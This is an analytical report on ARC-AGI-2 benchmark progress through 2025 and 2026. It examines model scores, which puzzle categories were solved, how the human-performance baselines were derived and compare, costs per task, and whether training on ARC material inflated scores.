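The comparison may also be unfair to Pro. OpenAI states under its results that both models ran at xhigh, but the table marks Pro's ARC-AGI-2 score as "high". A technical problem is a more likely reason for the lower setting than cost. At high, the run cost about $1,900, so an xhigh run could have cost five times as much and stayed within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes timeouts when the group tried to test GPT-5.2 Pro through OpenAI's API, so the group entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. One developer quoted by Mowshowitz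 found that requests at xhigh often failed to finish. Because ARC Prize counts missing answers as wrong, an xhigh run with many timeouts could have scored lower than the run at high.

On ARC-AGI-1, where both models ran at xhigh, Pro led Thinking by 4.3 points, or about one standard error. It also matched or beat Thinking on every other test for which OpenAI published both scores. Pro is therefore probably slightly better, but ARC-AGI-2 has too few tasks to confirm it. The benchmark would need nearly 12,000 tasks for a 1.3-point lead to reach two standard errors if the two models' errors were independent, and fewer if the models tended to fail on the same tasks.

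OpenAI put more emphasis on Pro's cost on ARC-AGI-1, where its 90.5% was the first score above 90%. Pro cost $11.64 a task, about 1/390 of the roughly $4,500 that o3-preview had cost a year earlier for a slightly lower score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of this reduction to less parallel computation. The cost per sample supports this explanation, since o3-preview used 1,024 samples per task at about $4.45 each, less than half the cost of a complete answer from Pro.

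The saving therefore came from needing fewer samples, which was tied to the improvement in the model. With only six samples per task, o3-preview had scored 76%. A system can use hundreds fewer samples and still score 90% only if its individual attempts are right more often or it has become much better at choosing among them.

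## Which kinds of puzzle were solved first

By December 2025 the best models solved about half of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, but total scores do not show which ones. Nobody seems to have published an analysis that sorts the solved tasks by kind and tracks them through the year. Most of the gain probably came from kinds of puzzle that nearly every model failed in March, though it is unclear which of those kinds models solved first.

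### The four design categories

Chollet and colleagues wanted puzzles that require combining familiar ideas in new ways, an ability they call compositional generalization. They describe four ways to build such puzzles and give a real task for each. The last column of the table adds the same demand to the invented puzzle in which coloured cells fall to the bottom of the grid.

| Category | Real task | What the solver must do | Change to the falling puzzle |
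|---|---|---|---|
| Several interacting rules | 898e7135 | Crop the picture to a framed rectangle, rescale the objects and fit each into the hole with its shape | Cells fall, and any that land beside a cell of the same colour merge with it |
| Steps that depend on earlier steps | cbebaa4b | Place objects one after another, each in a position and orientation set by those before it | Cells fall one at a time and slide off the pile that earlier cells have made |
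| Rules that change with context | b5ca7ac4 | Stack shapes on one side or the other, depending on a cue such as the colour of their outline | Cells fall if the grid has a blue frame and rise if it has a red one |
| Symbols defined inside the puzzle | e3721c99 | Recolour each shape by finding the coloured rectangle with the same number of holes | A key in the corner gives the distance that each colour falls |

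Symbols are the least familiar of these demands. Here is a much simplified version of e3721c99, with 0 for the background.

```
key      2 2 2        3 3 3 3 3
         2 0 2        3 0 3 0 3
         2 2 2        3 3 3 3 3

shape    5 5 5 5               3 3 3 3
         5 0 5 5               3 0 3 3
         5 5 5 5      ->       3 3 3 3
         5 5 0 5               3 3 0 3
         5 5 5 5               3 3 3 3
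```

In one puzzle, a shape has two holes, so it takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes. A solver that compares the two as pictures won't match them, because their sizes and outlines differ. It has to treat the rectangle as a symbol for "two holes" and give the shape the rectangle's colour.

In each category, a solver can understand most of the puzzle and still score zero. A mistake in the third step of cbebaa4b can misplace every later object. In b5ca7ac4, a solver may work out that the shapes stack up at the side but miss what decides which side. Chollet and colleagues thought models of the time might well work out the stacking but miss the rule for choosing the side.

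The categories also overlap. In e3721c99, for example, the solver has to count holes to use the key. ARC Prize used cbebaa4b in the launch announcement to illustrate rules that apply simultaneously or interact, but in the technical report to illustrate dependent steps. Neither publication gives the number of tasks in each category, so someone would have to label the tasks before a score could be broken down by category.

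### What models could do in March 2025

The launch announcement listed e3721c99, cbebaa4b and b5ca7ac4 as tasks that no frontier reasoning system had solved. On the symbol task, models checked for symmetry, tried mirroring and other transformations, and recognised connecting elements, but did not treat the symbols as having a meaning. When a rule depended on context, they tended to focus on superficial patterns and miss the principle that determined which version of the rule applied.

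Models also struggled when several rules interacted, but ARC Prize found that they could consistently discover and apply the rules in tasks with only one global rule, or very few. A global rule applies to the whole grid in the same way, as in "flip the grid upside down". Two months later, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* repeated this account of what remained hard.

These observations come from studying models' answers and don't include a success rate for each category. The foundation wrote new tasks to target these weaknesses, so the evaluation sets probably contain more such tasks than a neutral sample of puzzles would. The categories are best read as a list of what early 2025 models did badly.

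### Where the gains probably came from

Models scored at most about 4% at launch, so if they could consistently solve tasks with one or very few global rules, such tasks can't make up much of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 63.5 of the 120 semi-private tasks in December. Even if ten of those had simple global rules, which is about as many tasks as Claude Opus 4 solved in total in the spring, the other 50 or so must have involved interacting rules, dependent steps, context, symbols or some similar complication.

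The weak point in this argument is the word "consistently". ARC Prize may have observed the models' success mainly on small grids. A model that finds a simple rule may still miscount a row when applying it to a large grid full of objects. Some of the 50 tasks could therefore have simple rules that earlier models found but applied incorrectly. Most of the tasks probably don't have simple rules, since Chollet and colleagues set out to give tasks several rules.

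The December scores are consistent with almost any degree of unevenness in progress across categories. If each category had 30 tasks, GPT-5.2 Thinking could have failed every task in one category and still reached its score by solving about 70% of the rest.

Later scores are more informative. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026, which leaves about five failed tasks. The model therefore solved more than half of any category with more than ten tasks. Vahdati and colleagues wrote in their early 2026 survey that all approaches still handled context-dependent rules poorly, though they gave no success rate for such tasks. GPT-6.2's score makes that statement outdated. The best system in their survey had already reached 84.6%, so even then the statement could be true of that system only if context-dependent tasks were a small group that accounted for many of its failures.

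### Were the three launch examples solved in 2025?

This question could be answered from the models' outputs and individual task scores that ARC Prize publishes on Hugging Face for the public tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Tasks*, an online tool for browsing human and AI results on those tasks, has columns for each task's identifier, data set and human results but not its kind of rule. The companies' announcements and ARC Prize's commentary on the 2025 models do not appear to mention when any model first solved tasks e3721c99, cbebaa4b or b5ca7ac4.

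Models failed nearly all the tasks in March 2025, so these three were not unusual in being unsolved. If they are of average difficulty, a model that solves 53% of tasks has roughly a 90% chance of solving at least one of them and a 15% chance of solving all three. The foundation chose them to illustrate weaknesses, so they may be harder than average and the true chances may be lower.

By July 2026, models had probably solved all three. ARC Prize reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 117 of the 120 public tasks at one or both of two effort levels. Three tasks picked at random would have a 93% chance of all being among those 117.

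However, a success in 2026 would be weak evidence of reasoning. The launch announcement published pictures of the three puzzles, and the technical report explains in plain English how the holes in e3721c99 determine the colours. A later model's training data may have included that explanation.

### Human difficulty, grid size and thinking time

An experiment with puzzles outside ARC-AGI-2 suggests that the order in which models solve puzzles only partly matches how easy people find them. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared people and language models on 100 puzzles from several families, including arithmetic, mazes and Minesweeper. It measured difficulty by how long people took to reach a correct answer and how many reasoning tokens the models used.

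The comparison used correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation and −1 means a complete reversal. Within a family, puzzles that were harder for people tended to be harder for models too, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Correlations between models were about the same. With all the families pooled, the correlation between people and models fell to between −0.51 and −0.32, while correlations between models stayed high. Arithmetic was the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model.

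If the same is true of ARC-AGI-2, human results might predict which of two symbol puzzles a model solves first, but not whether it solves symbol puzzles before puzzles with dependent steps. Difficulty for people is even less likely to match difficulty for models because the foundation looked for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI.

The human data are also limited, since only two to ten people attempted each task, according to Chollet and colleagues. If three of four people solve a puzzle, its measured solve rate is 75%, with a standard error of about 22 points. Such rates can be used to match the average difficulty of whole sets, but they are unreliable for ranking individual puzzles.

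Grid size affects failure in a simpler way, because a model has to get every cell right. The table shows how often the whole grid would be correct if a model found the correct rule but made independent errors when filling in the cells.

| Output grid | Cells | One error per 1,000 cells | One error per 10,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 19 by 19 | 361 | 70% | 96% |
| 30 by 30 | 900 | 41% | 91% |

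A model that often made mistakes in applying rules would solve the small grids first, even if all the rules were equally hard to find. As it made fewer of these mistakes, most of its new successes would come on large grids.

There is some evidence for this effect on ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024, o3-preview solved 366 of the 400 public evaluation tasks. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, anokas argued that when the model failed, it often seemed to have trouble with the data format rather than the idea behind the puzzle, and that the length of the task was the decisive factor.

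*Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) tested a simpler skill on the older models GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and Claude 3.7 (with and without thinking). In one test, the model had to name the quarter of a grid that contained an X. All four did well on small grids. On the largest, accuracy fell to around 60% for the Claude models and to between 20% and 30% for the OpenAI models, about the same as random guessing. The models often misread the grid, but then usually chose the quarter that matched their misreading.

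That pattern supports anokas's view that perception comes before reasoning as a source of error. But the grids in the test ran up to 300 by 300, and the largest ARC grid, at 30 by 30, is near the small end of that range. ARC also requires a solver to reproduce hundreds of cells exactly instead of locating one. No one has tested whether grid size predicted the order in which models solved ARC-AGI-2 tasks during 2025. Such a test would have to separate the effect of size from that of the kind of rule, because larger grids tend to hold more objects and leave room for more rules.

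Thinking time is the best-documented predictor of whether a model solves a puzzle. In ARC Prize's April 2025 tests, the answers that o3 and o4-mini returned sooner were more accurate. In 2026, Nguyen and Trinh found that open models were rarely right when they reached their token limit and were forced to answer. Puzzles that need less thinking were therefore probably solved first. But thinking time doesn't show what kind of puzzles these were, because a model may think for a long time about a short rule it has failed to find.

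### Attempts to classify the puzzles

Vahdati and colleagues estimate that the average number of basic operations a solution combines rose from 1.3 in ARC-AGI-1 to 2.7 in ARC-AGI-2. They call this increase the only systematic difference between the two versions and conclude that combining operations is what limits current systems.

Chollet and colleagues do not explain how they counted the steps, and the count depends heavily on what qualifies as a basic operation. "Fit each object into the hole with its shape" could be one step or five: find the objects, find the holes, compare the shapes, rescale and move. They list other differences, including larger grids and more objects.

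The scores suggest that depth, if the estimate is right, explains only part of the gap. Suppose that a model carries out every step with the same reliability. A rule with 2.7 steps is then 2.7/1.3, or about 2.08, times as long as one with 1.3 steps, and the ARC-AGI-2 score should be roughly the ARC-AGI-1 score raised to that power:

o3 (high): 0.608^2.08 ≈ 36% (actual score 6.5%)

GPT-5.1: 0.728^2.08 ≈ 52% (actual score 17.6%)

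GPT-5.2: 0.862^2.08 ≈ 73% (actual score 52.9%)

The prediction is far too high for all three models. Matching the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 required an exponent of 5.5, so either the puzzles take many more steps than the survey's estimate or each step is harder than before. Large grids and context-dependent choices could make steps harder.

The survey comes closest to ranking kinds of puzzle in its account of ARC-AGI-1. More than 90% of systems solved simple transformations that apply uniformly to the grid. Success rates were 40% to 60% for operations on objects combined with geometric changes, and below 10% for multi-step reasoning. This pattern fits ARC Prize's observation that simple global rules came first. However, the survey's figures cover a mixture of systems built over several years and no longer fit the best models of late 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so it must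 have solved most of the multi-step tasks unless there were very few.

Ingram and Merritt (2025) tried to make classification systematic in *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning*. They sorted the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks into nine categories by the operations in each task's re-arc program, which generates unlimited examples of that task. Fixed rules for reading the code assigned the categories with 97.5% accuracy.

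ARC-AGI-2 tasks come without such programs, so Ingram and Merritt trained a small neural network to recognise the categories from the grids alone. It was right 36.25% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among nine categories. It reached 95.24% accuracy on the category that covers topological ideas, such as whether regions connect.

Those two figures exactly match 29 correct answers out of 80 and 20 out of 21. If those were the counts, the network labelled only nine of the other 59 tasks correctly, or 15%, barely better than guessing. A network that assigns the topological label too freely would produce this result. When Ingram and Merritt applied it to ARC-AGI-2, all of its most confident labels fell into the topological category and one other. That may reflect the network's bias more than the benchmark's contents, so the labels are too unreliable to show which kinds of task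 the 2025 models solved.

The taxonomy does better on the tasks it was built from. Other researchers had trained 400 specialist models for a project called ViTARC, one per task, on up to a million examples each. Ingram and Merritt found that these models averaged 77.7% on the kinds of task classed in the taxonomy as well suited to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and 51.9% on the kinds classed as least suited. The model trained on a puzzle about packing shapes into a space still scored 0%. The kind of rule clearly matters for a network that has to produce the grid in one go.

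Ingram and Merritt's explanation is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers and so can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. If that limit applied to reasoning models, tasks like cbebaa4b, where each placement depends on the one before, should be among the last solved. But a reasoning model can write down where it has put the first object, read that back and continue from there, so longer chains of thought should help most with this kind of puzzle. Nobody has shown that they did, but the limit Ingram and Merritt infer from a model with 1.7 million parameters need not apply to GPT-5.2.

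Exact scoring, which counts a grid as solved only if every cell is right, could also explain the paper's main evidence that models fail at combining steps. On 210 of 302 tasks, the paper's model got more than 80% of cells right but fewer than 10% of whole grids. A model that got 98% of cells right and made independent errors would complete only 13% of 10 by 10 grids.

A benchmark built around categories from the start would avoid the labelling problem. ConceptARC, published in 2023, is an ARC-style set that groups tasks by concept and presents each concept in several contexts. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) used it to examine the rules behind the answers of three reasoning models. ConceptARC's puzzles are meant to be simple for people, so it can't substitute for ARC-AGI-2, where the foundation removed any task if a single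 program would solve both it and another task.

### What remained hard in 2026

ARC Prize lists whether Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, passed or failed each public task at high and at maximum effort.

| Result for Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation tasks | ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at both levels | 106 | 395 |
| Solved only at maximum | 8 | 0 |
| Solved only at high | 3 | 1 |
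| Failed at both levels | 3 | 4 |

Of the 14 ARC-AGI-2 tasks the model failed at least once, it solved eight only at maximum effort and three only at high effort. Extra thinking may account for some of the eight, but it can't account for the three. If effort made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in four.

The model failed three tasks at both high and maximum effort. If its 11 failures at high effort and six at maximum had fallen on tasks independently, an overlap of three or more would occur only about once in 100 cases. Some puzzles are evidently harder than others for this model, but the counts are not enough to show what those three have in common or which design category they belong to.

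Weaker models' results vary much more from run to run, which would make it harder to reconstruct the order in which puzzles were solved in 2025. *PotARCin* measured this variation on ARC-AGI-1 tasks, mostly at low effort and under its stricter test. Of the tasks a model passed in at least one run, the share it passed in every run ranged from 49% for Kimi K2.5 to 79% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same share for Opus 5 in the table above is 91%. A model that solves a puzzle half the time may fail it in its only official run, and the next model may then appear to be the first to solve it. Dating the first success for each kind of puzzle would therefore take repeated runs of the 2025 models and a reliable label for every task.

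## How the scores compare with people

GPT-5.2 Pro had the best official score of 2025, 54.2%. Published figures for human performance ranged from under 50% to 100%, so the model could look slightly better than people or far worse. All of these figures come from one study, which the ARC Prize Foundation ran to select and calibrate the tasks.

### The human study

The foundation tested 407 people in 515 sessions of 90 minutes, mostly in San Diego, between November 2024 and May 2025. Chollet and colleagues report that up to 34 people at a time worked individually at computers in a conference room. After a short survey and a tutorial, they received candidate tasks in random order. Participants earned $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 per task solved. Performance had no clear relationship with occupation, programming skill, puzzle experience or the other recorded traits.

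Participants made 13,405 attempts at individual test grids, and 8,277 of those attempts (62%) succeeded. The grids came from about 1,400 candidate tasks, many of which never entered the benchmark. Viewing a task for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so participants who then skipped it were counted as failing.

The median attempt took 2.3 minutes, and the average time to complete a task was 2.7 minutes. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the report on the benchmark's third version, gives about five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 task and 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task. The five-minute figure seems inconsistent with the length of the sessions, which left at most four and a half minutes per candidate task, even if the time for the survey and tutorial is included. The tasks in the evaluation sets may have taken longer than the average candidate task.

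A candidate task advanced if at least two people each solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. For a task with two grids, this rule alone doesn't require anyone to solve both. Chollet and colleagues also report that two independent testers completed each task in the three evaluation sets.

### Why 100% is not anyone's score

ARC Prize lists a "human panel" at 100% on ARC-AGI-2, which means that at least two testers solved each task. No participant in the study could have tried the whole semi-private set. The average participant attempted 33 of the 1,848 candidate grids. If the semi-private set has about 172 grids, the number in the public set, a typical participant saw about three of them.

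The selection rule also guarantees the panel's 100% score. The foundation dropped every task with fewer than two solvers, so the score would be perfect however badly people did on the dropped tasks. More than 300 candidate tasks had too few solvers, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong that uses numbers read from a chart in the technical report.

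*ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of analogical reasoning, did not remove tasks that failed the same rule. Of its 200 tasks, 96% were solved by at least two people, while average human accuracy was only 69%. A gap like this is expected, because if seven people each have a 66% chance of solving a puzzle and their failures are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least two of them will solve it.

ARC-AGI-1 does have individual human scores. Two people attempted all 100 of its private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. Together they solved every task, so they missed five different tasks, leaving 95 that both solved. Under the two-solver rule, the pair would score 95%, less than either person alone. The launch table gives 98% as ARC-AGI-1's panel score, which the LessWrong post interprets as the higher of the two individual scores. However, according to a note under the table, the ARC-AGI-1 human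 figures come from the public tasks, so the 98% may also be a pooled result.

### The competing averages

| Average | What it covers, according to the foundation |
|---|---|
| 60% | The average of the human panel, on the semi-private set (March 2025) |
| 62% | All attempts at candidate grids, including rejected tasks |
| 66% | The 120 public evaluation tasks, or the tasks that the average test-taker attempted |
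| 75% | The share of testers who solved each test grid in the final benchmark, averaged over the grids |

ARC Prize published the 60% figure at launch, before testing ended, and doesn't explain why later documents use 66%. Test sessions held after launch may have raised the average.

The descriptions of the 66% and 75% have also changed. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues wrote that the average test-taker solved 66% of attempted tasks. In a revision dated January 2026, they described the 66% as the share of all attempted test grids that people solved, and the 75% as the same results averaged by task.

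Weighting alone can produce such a difference. Suppose two people try an easy puzzle and both solve it, while ten try a hard one and five solve it. The average of the two solve rates is 75%, but only seven of the 12 attempts, or 58%, succeeded. If this explains the foundation's figures, 75% is the fairer figure to compare with a model's score, which also gives every task equal weight.

The LessWrong post gives a different explanation, that the 75% includes the easier training tasks. The post's solver counts, read from the chart, support this once they are divided by the correct number of testers.

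### The LessWrong estimate

The post estimates a human average for the semi-private tasks themselves. Its first version estimated that about 4.3 people solved each task, and a later revision raised this to 4.8. Chollet and colleagues had stated that about 9 or 10 participants attempted each task, so the revised estimate gives a human average of 48% to 53%. On that basis, both GPT-5.2 Pro and Poetiq's program scored higher than the average person.

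The estimate is probably too low, because it divides by 9 or 10 people per task, which seems too high. The study's 13,405 attempts average 9.5 for each of the 1,417 candidate tasks, which matches the foundation's figure. But each attempt covers a single test grid, so anyone who tried both grids of a two-grid task is counted twice. Dividing by the 1,848 grids instead gives about 7.3 people per grid. The January 2026 revision also gives a range of 2 to 10 people per task, which makes an average of 9 or 10 unlikely.

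An average of 4.8 solvers out of 7.3 testers per task is 66%. ARC Prize also gives 66% as the average for the 120 public evaluation tasks, which are about as difficult on average.

The corrected number also helps explain the 75%. The post counts about 350 training tasks in the chart, with an average of 6.4 solvers. The 360 evaluation tasks average 4.8 solvers, so the average across both sets is 5.6, or 77% of 7.3. This is close to 75%, which suggests that the 75% covers training and evaluation tasks together, while the 66% covers the evaluation tasks alone.

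This reconstruction assumes that the semi-private tasks had about as many testers as the average candidate task. The foundation's human testing data, now on Hugging Face, could provide a better check if someone counted how many different people attempted and solved each public evaluation task. The foundation promised to release data only for the public tasks, but the result should hold for the semi-private set too because the sets match.

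### The best 2025 score against each line

The table converts each human figure into tasks, for comparison with GPT-5.2 Pro's 65.

| Human figure | Equivalent out of 120 tasks | GPT-5.2 Pro's lead or deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 48% (low LessWrong estimate) | 57.6 | +7.4 |
| 53% (high LessWrong estimate) | 63.6 | +1.4 |
| 60% | 72.0 | −7.0 |
| 66% | 79.2 | −14.2 |
| 75% | 90.0 | −25.0 |
| 100% (human panel) | 120.0 | −55.0 |

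GPT-5.2 Pro's score is 1.3 standard errors below 60%, a gap that could be due to chance. It is 2.6 standard errors below 66%, the best-supported human average, so the model probably did worse than the average test-taker. It may still have beaten many individuals, since participants' accuracy varied considerably.

Poetiq's program first beat the human average on the public tasks in December, using GPT-5.2. The foundation puts that average at 66%. The Decoder had reported in November that the program's score on these tasks beat the human average, but it compared the score with an average of 60%.

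Land's solver, which combined GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, was the first to achieve a verified score above 66% with 2025 models. Land submitted it on 15 December 2025, and the foundation announced its score of 72.9% on 3 February 2026. That score is 1.7 standard errors above 66%, so a combination of 2025 models had probably overtaken the average test-taker before the year ended, though no single model had an official score that high.

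### What may have lowered the human scores

The pay gave people a reason to abandon hard puzzles. At the study's overall success rate, a typical 2.3-minute attempt earned about $1.35 a minute in bonuses. Spending ten more minutes on a puzzle with an even chance of solving it would earn 25 cents a minute on average. Because the session had a fixed length, someone who wanted to earn more would have gone to the next puzzle.

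Chollet and colleagues observed that most participants worked through the tasks in order, as instructed, and occasionally went back to one they had missed. The median time was 2.2 minutes for solved tasks and 2.3 minutes for all attempts, which suggests that people usually gave up on a task after about as long as it took to solve one. With unlimited time, they would probably have solved more.

Testers also had to colour each answer by hand in an interface with few controls, so they could fail a puzzle they understood because of a slip.

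Ambiguous puzzles would also lower scores. The LessWrong post suggests that some tasks may have two or three equally valid answers, in which case a perfect solver would average only 50% or 33% on them. Those percentages apply to a single guess, but solvers get two attempts. A perfect solver who submitted a different answer each time would always get a two-answer puzzle right, and would get a three-answer puzzle right 67% of the time.

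People may still lose points on ambiguous puzzles, because someone who has found one convincing rule may not think to look for another. But such puzzles can't be common, because if a quarter of the semi-private tasks had three equally valid answers, even a perfect solver would average about 92%, and models have since scored higher.

According to the post, it was more likely that many puzzles were simply tricky and took a lucky idea to solve, in which case AI systems could approach 100% even if people averaged about 50%. The 2026 scores fit this explanation much better.

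The foundation used the same attempts to choose tasks and to measure how well people did on them, which made people look better. If seven people try a puzzle that only one person in ten can solve, at least two will succeed about 15% of the time. The puzzle would then enter the benchmark with a recorded solve rate of at least 29%, almost three times its true rate. A fresh group of testers would probably score slightly below 66% under the same conditions.

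In the launch table, people averaged 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that they found the two versions about equally hard. The comparison is weak because the groups differed. According to the LessWrong post, the ARC-AGI-1 study recruited 1,729 workers online, while the foundation's ARC-AGI-2 participants took the test in person and earned a bonus for each solution. If ARC-AGI-2 tasks take people several times as long as ARC-AGI-1 tasks, they are harder in at least that sense.

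### What a human answer costs

ARC Prize reports a human cost of $17 a task, based on the attendance fee and the $5 bonus. It set the fee high enough to get people to show up, though only 70% of those who registered did. It believes the human cost could be as low as $2 to $5 a task.

The $17 human cost seems to be per solved task. An average session covered about 20 tasks, with the equivalent of 12 solved. Dividing the fee by the number of solved tasks and adding the bonus gives $14 to $17 per task, while dividing the whole payment by the number of attempted tasks gives $9 to $11. Models' costs cover every attempted task, including failures.

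The table puts the two GPT-5.2 models on both footings, using the costs in *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*.

| Solver | Cost per attempted task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| People in the study | $9 to $11 (reconstructed) | $17 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | $1.90 | $3.59 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $15.72 | $29.00 |

GPT-5.2 Thinking cost much less than the study's participants, while GPT-5.2 Pro cost more. Compared with the foundation's estimate of $2 to $5, even GPT-5.2 Thinking had no clear cost advantage.

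Vahdati and colleagues estimate a much lower human cost of $0.30 to $0.60 a task, based on one to two minutes of work at the median wage. They conclude that AI systems cost 10 to 100 times as much for comparable performance. But people took 2.7 minutes on average for ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which comes to about $0.80 at the same wage, or $1.50 if the foundation's later figure of five minutes is right. GPT-5.2 Thinking cost 1.3 to 2.4 times as much as these human costs, though it solved fewer tasks than the average tester.

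The wage-based estimate leaves out the costs of recruitment, supervision and the room, which the $17 figure partly includes. It is also a marginal cost, while the commercial price of a model may include the provider's profit. A fair comparison depends on whether the buyer already has someone willing to do the tasks. By August 2026, Grok 4.6 scored slightly above 66% for $0.76 a task, so the average tester no longer had a clear cost advantage, even at the median wage.

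### The gap in 2026 and the claims of 2025

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | Tasks short of the human panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Gemini 3 Deep Think (upgraded) | 84.6% | 18.5 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 9.0 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 11.5 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 6.0 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 5.0 |

In February 2026, Deep Think scored above every published human average, at a cost of $13.62 a task according to Vahdati and colleagues. The best official score had risen from below 60% to above 75% in about two months. High scores then became common, with 20 of the 38 models that ARC Prize lists with results between 9 June and 20 November 2026 scoring above 66%.

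In spring 2025, models scored far below people by any of these measures. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* compared o3 with an average of 60% for "typical humans off the street". Even the lowest LessWrong estimate would have left a gap of 40 points. However, the post wrongly forecast slow progress.

By December, claims about the gap between models and people depended mostly on which human score was used. Vahdati and colleagues put human performance at 100% and report a gap of 46 points to GPT-5.2 Pro, although their survey also mentions the 60% average. Their gap compares one model with the pooled successes of several hundred people. Against the 66% average, GPT-5.2 Pro was 12 points behind. The claim that GPT-5.2 had surpassed the human baseline relied on an estimate of that baseline that was probably more than ten points too low.

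Neither averages nor pooled results show how well a capable person would do with enough time. The foundation has since moved towards typical performance for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* measures efficiency against the median player instead of the second-best. For ARC-AGI-2, nobody who attempted all 120 semi-private tasks has a published score, so it is unclear whether GPT-6.2 beats the best individuals or only matches them.

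Testing this would take one person under seven hours, or five of the foundation's sessions, assuming about 172 grids at 2.3 minutes each. At the study's rates, that would cost at most $1,350, less than the roughly $1,900 it cost to run GPT-5.2 Pro on the same set.

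## What explains the rise: better reasoning or familiarity with ARC puzzles

Models from late 2025 may have scored higher because they reasoned better, or because they had been trained on ARC puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that training on the puzzles contributed. Its co-founder Mike Knoop argued this in the foundation's review of the year on 5 December 2025, six days before OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and the foundation repeated the argument in its technical report in January 2026.

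### The argument for familiarity

Overfitting usually means that a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Hidden test tasks reveal this. When ARC Prize introduced its verified scores, it wrote that testing on unseen tasks "ensures that systems are truly demonstrating general reasoning capabilities". The December argument against that assurance has four steps.

1. The foundation matched its public and hidden evaluation sets so that, as ARC Prize put it, performance on one would be "reliably predictive" of performance on another.
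2. Companies train their models on a lot of public ARC material. OpenAI trained o3-preview on the public ARC-AGI-1 training set, as ARC Prize reported, and Anthropic also trained Claude Opus 4.5 on ARC-AGI-1 tasks.
3. A reasoning model can solve problems that differ somewhat from its training data, as long as it knows the general area well.
4. The hidden tasks resemble the public ones closely enough to fall within that range. A model can therefore do well on them without having seen any, and its skill may not extend to other kinds of problem.

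Chollet and colleagues call this knowledge overfitting. It raises hidden scores along with public ones, so hidden tasks can't detect it.

The invented puzzle from the start of this report shows what a model might gain from practice. Falling and flipping both fit the two examples, but so do stranger rules, such as "move every coloured cell down two rows and wrap around at the edge". The examples give no reason to prefer one over another. Studying a thousand published tasks would teach a solver which rules the designers tend to use, making it more likely to try falling and flipping in its two attempts.

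Some of this practice is legitimate. The foundation published the training tasks so that solvers could learn the format and the core knowledge that people acquire in early childhood. It therefore objects only to excessive practice, and it has not said how much is excessive.

The foundation can't tell whether the overfitting was deliberate. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had a motive, since all four reported ARC scores for their models in 2025. The Decoder wrote in November that labs were tuning their systems to ARC's specific logic, but it gave no details of how any company trained its models.

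### What the colour names prove

The foundation's main evidence is an excerpt from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning, which it saw while testing the model: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The prompt contained grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colours. ARC displays 3 as green and 6 as magenta.

Deep Think had almost certainly learned ARC's colours in training and recognised the format from the digits alone. A model that picked names at random from ARC's ten colours would get both digits right once in 90 tries. Deep Think's answers also didn't match the common scheme for coloured text in computer terminals, where 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

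The excerpt is weaker evidence that the model had practised on the puzzles. The published task files contain only digits, so the colour names must have come from elsewhere, such as solver code, articles or forum discussions. ARC-AGI-1 uses the same colours, so Deep Think could have learned them without seeing any ARC-AGI-2 task.

Knowing that 3 is green also doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule. The foundation didn't publish a comparison showing that weaker models lacked this knowledge. If o3 also had it when it scored 3%, it wouldn't explain the later rise in scores. Chollet and colleagues believe that familiarity helped models solve ARC tasks but acknowledge that they can't measure by how much.

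The foundation could measure part of the effect of familiarity by giving models the same hidden tasks with unfamiliar symbols in place of the digits. If scores fell sharply, that would suggest that recognising the format matters. Even a small drop would not rule out familiarity, because a model could still benefit from knowing the kinds of rule that ARC's designers prefer.

### What practice alone can and cannot explain

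Practice on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles is evidently not enough to solve those in ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-1 tasks had been public since 2019, so the models that scored in single digits on ARC-AGI-2 in spring 2025 could have trained on them too. o3-preview certainly had, yet its estimated ARC-AGI-2 score was far below Gemini 3 Pro's, even though the two did about equally well on ARC-AGI-1.

If familiarity explains the rise, the later models must have had more or better practice. They could have trained on the ARC-AGI-2 tasks published in March 2025 or on synthetic puzzles in the same style. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks came out before GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff but after Gemini 3 Pro's.

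The 2025 Kaggle contest gives some idea of how much intensive training on similar puzzles can raise scores. The winning team, NVARC, built on the ARChitects program that had won in 2024 and made heavy use of synthetic puzzles. Its program scored 24.0% on the private set for $0.20 a task, while the ARChitects program had scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in March. Vahdati and colleagues report that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples. NVARC made other improvements, but training on similar puzzles probably contributed many of the 21 points gained.

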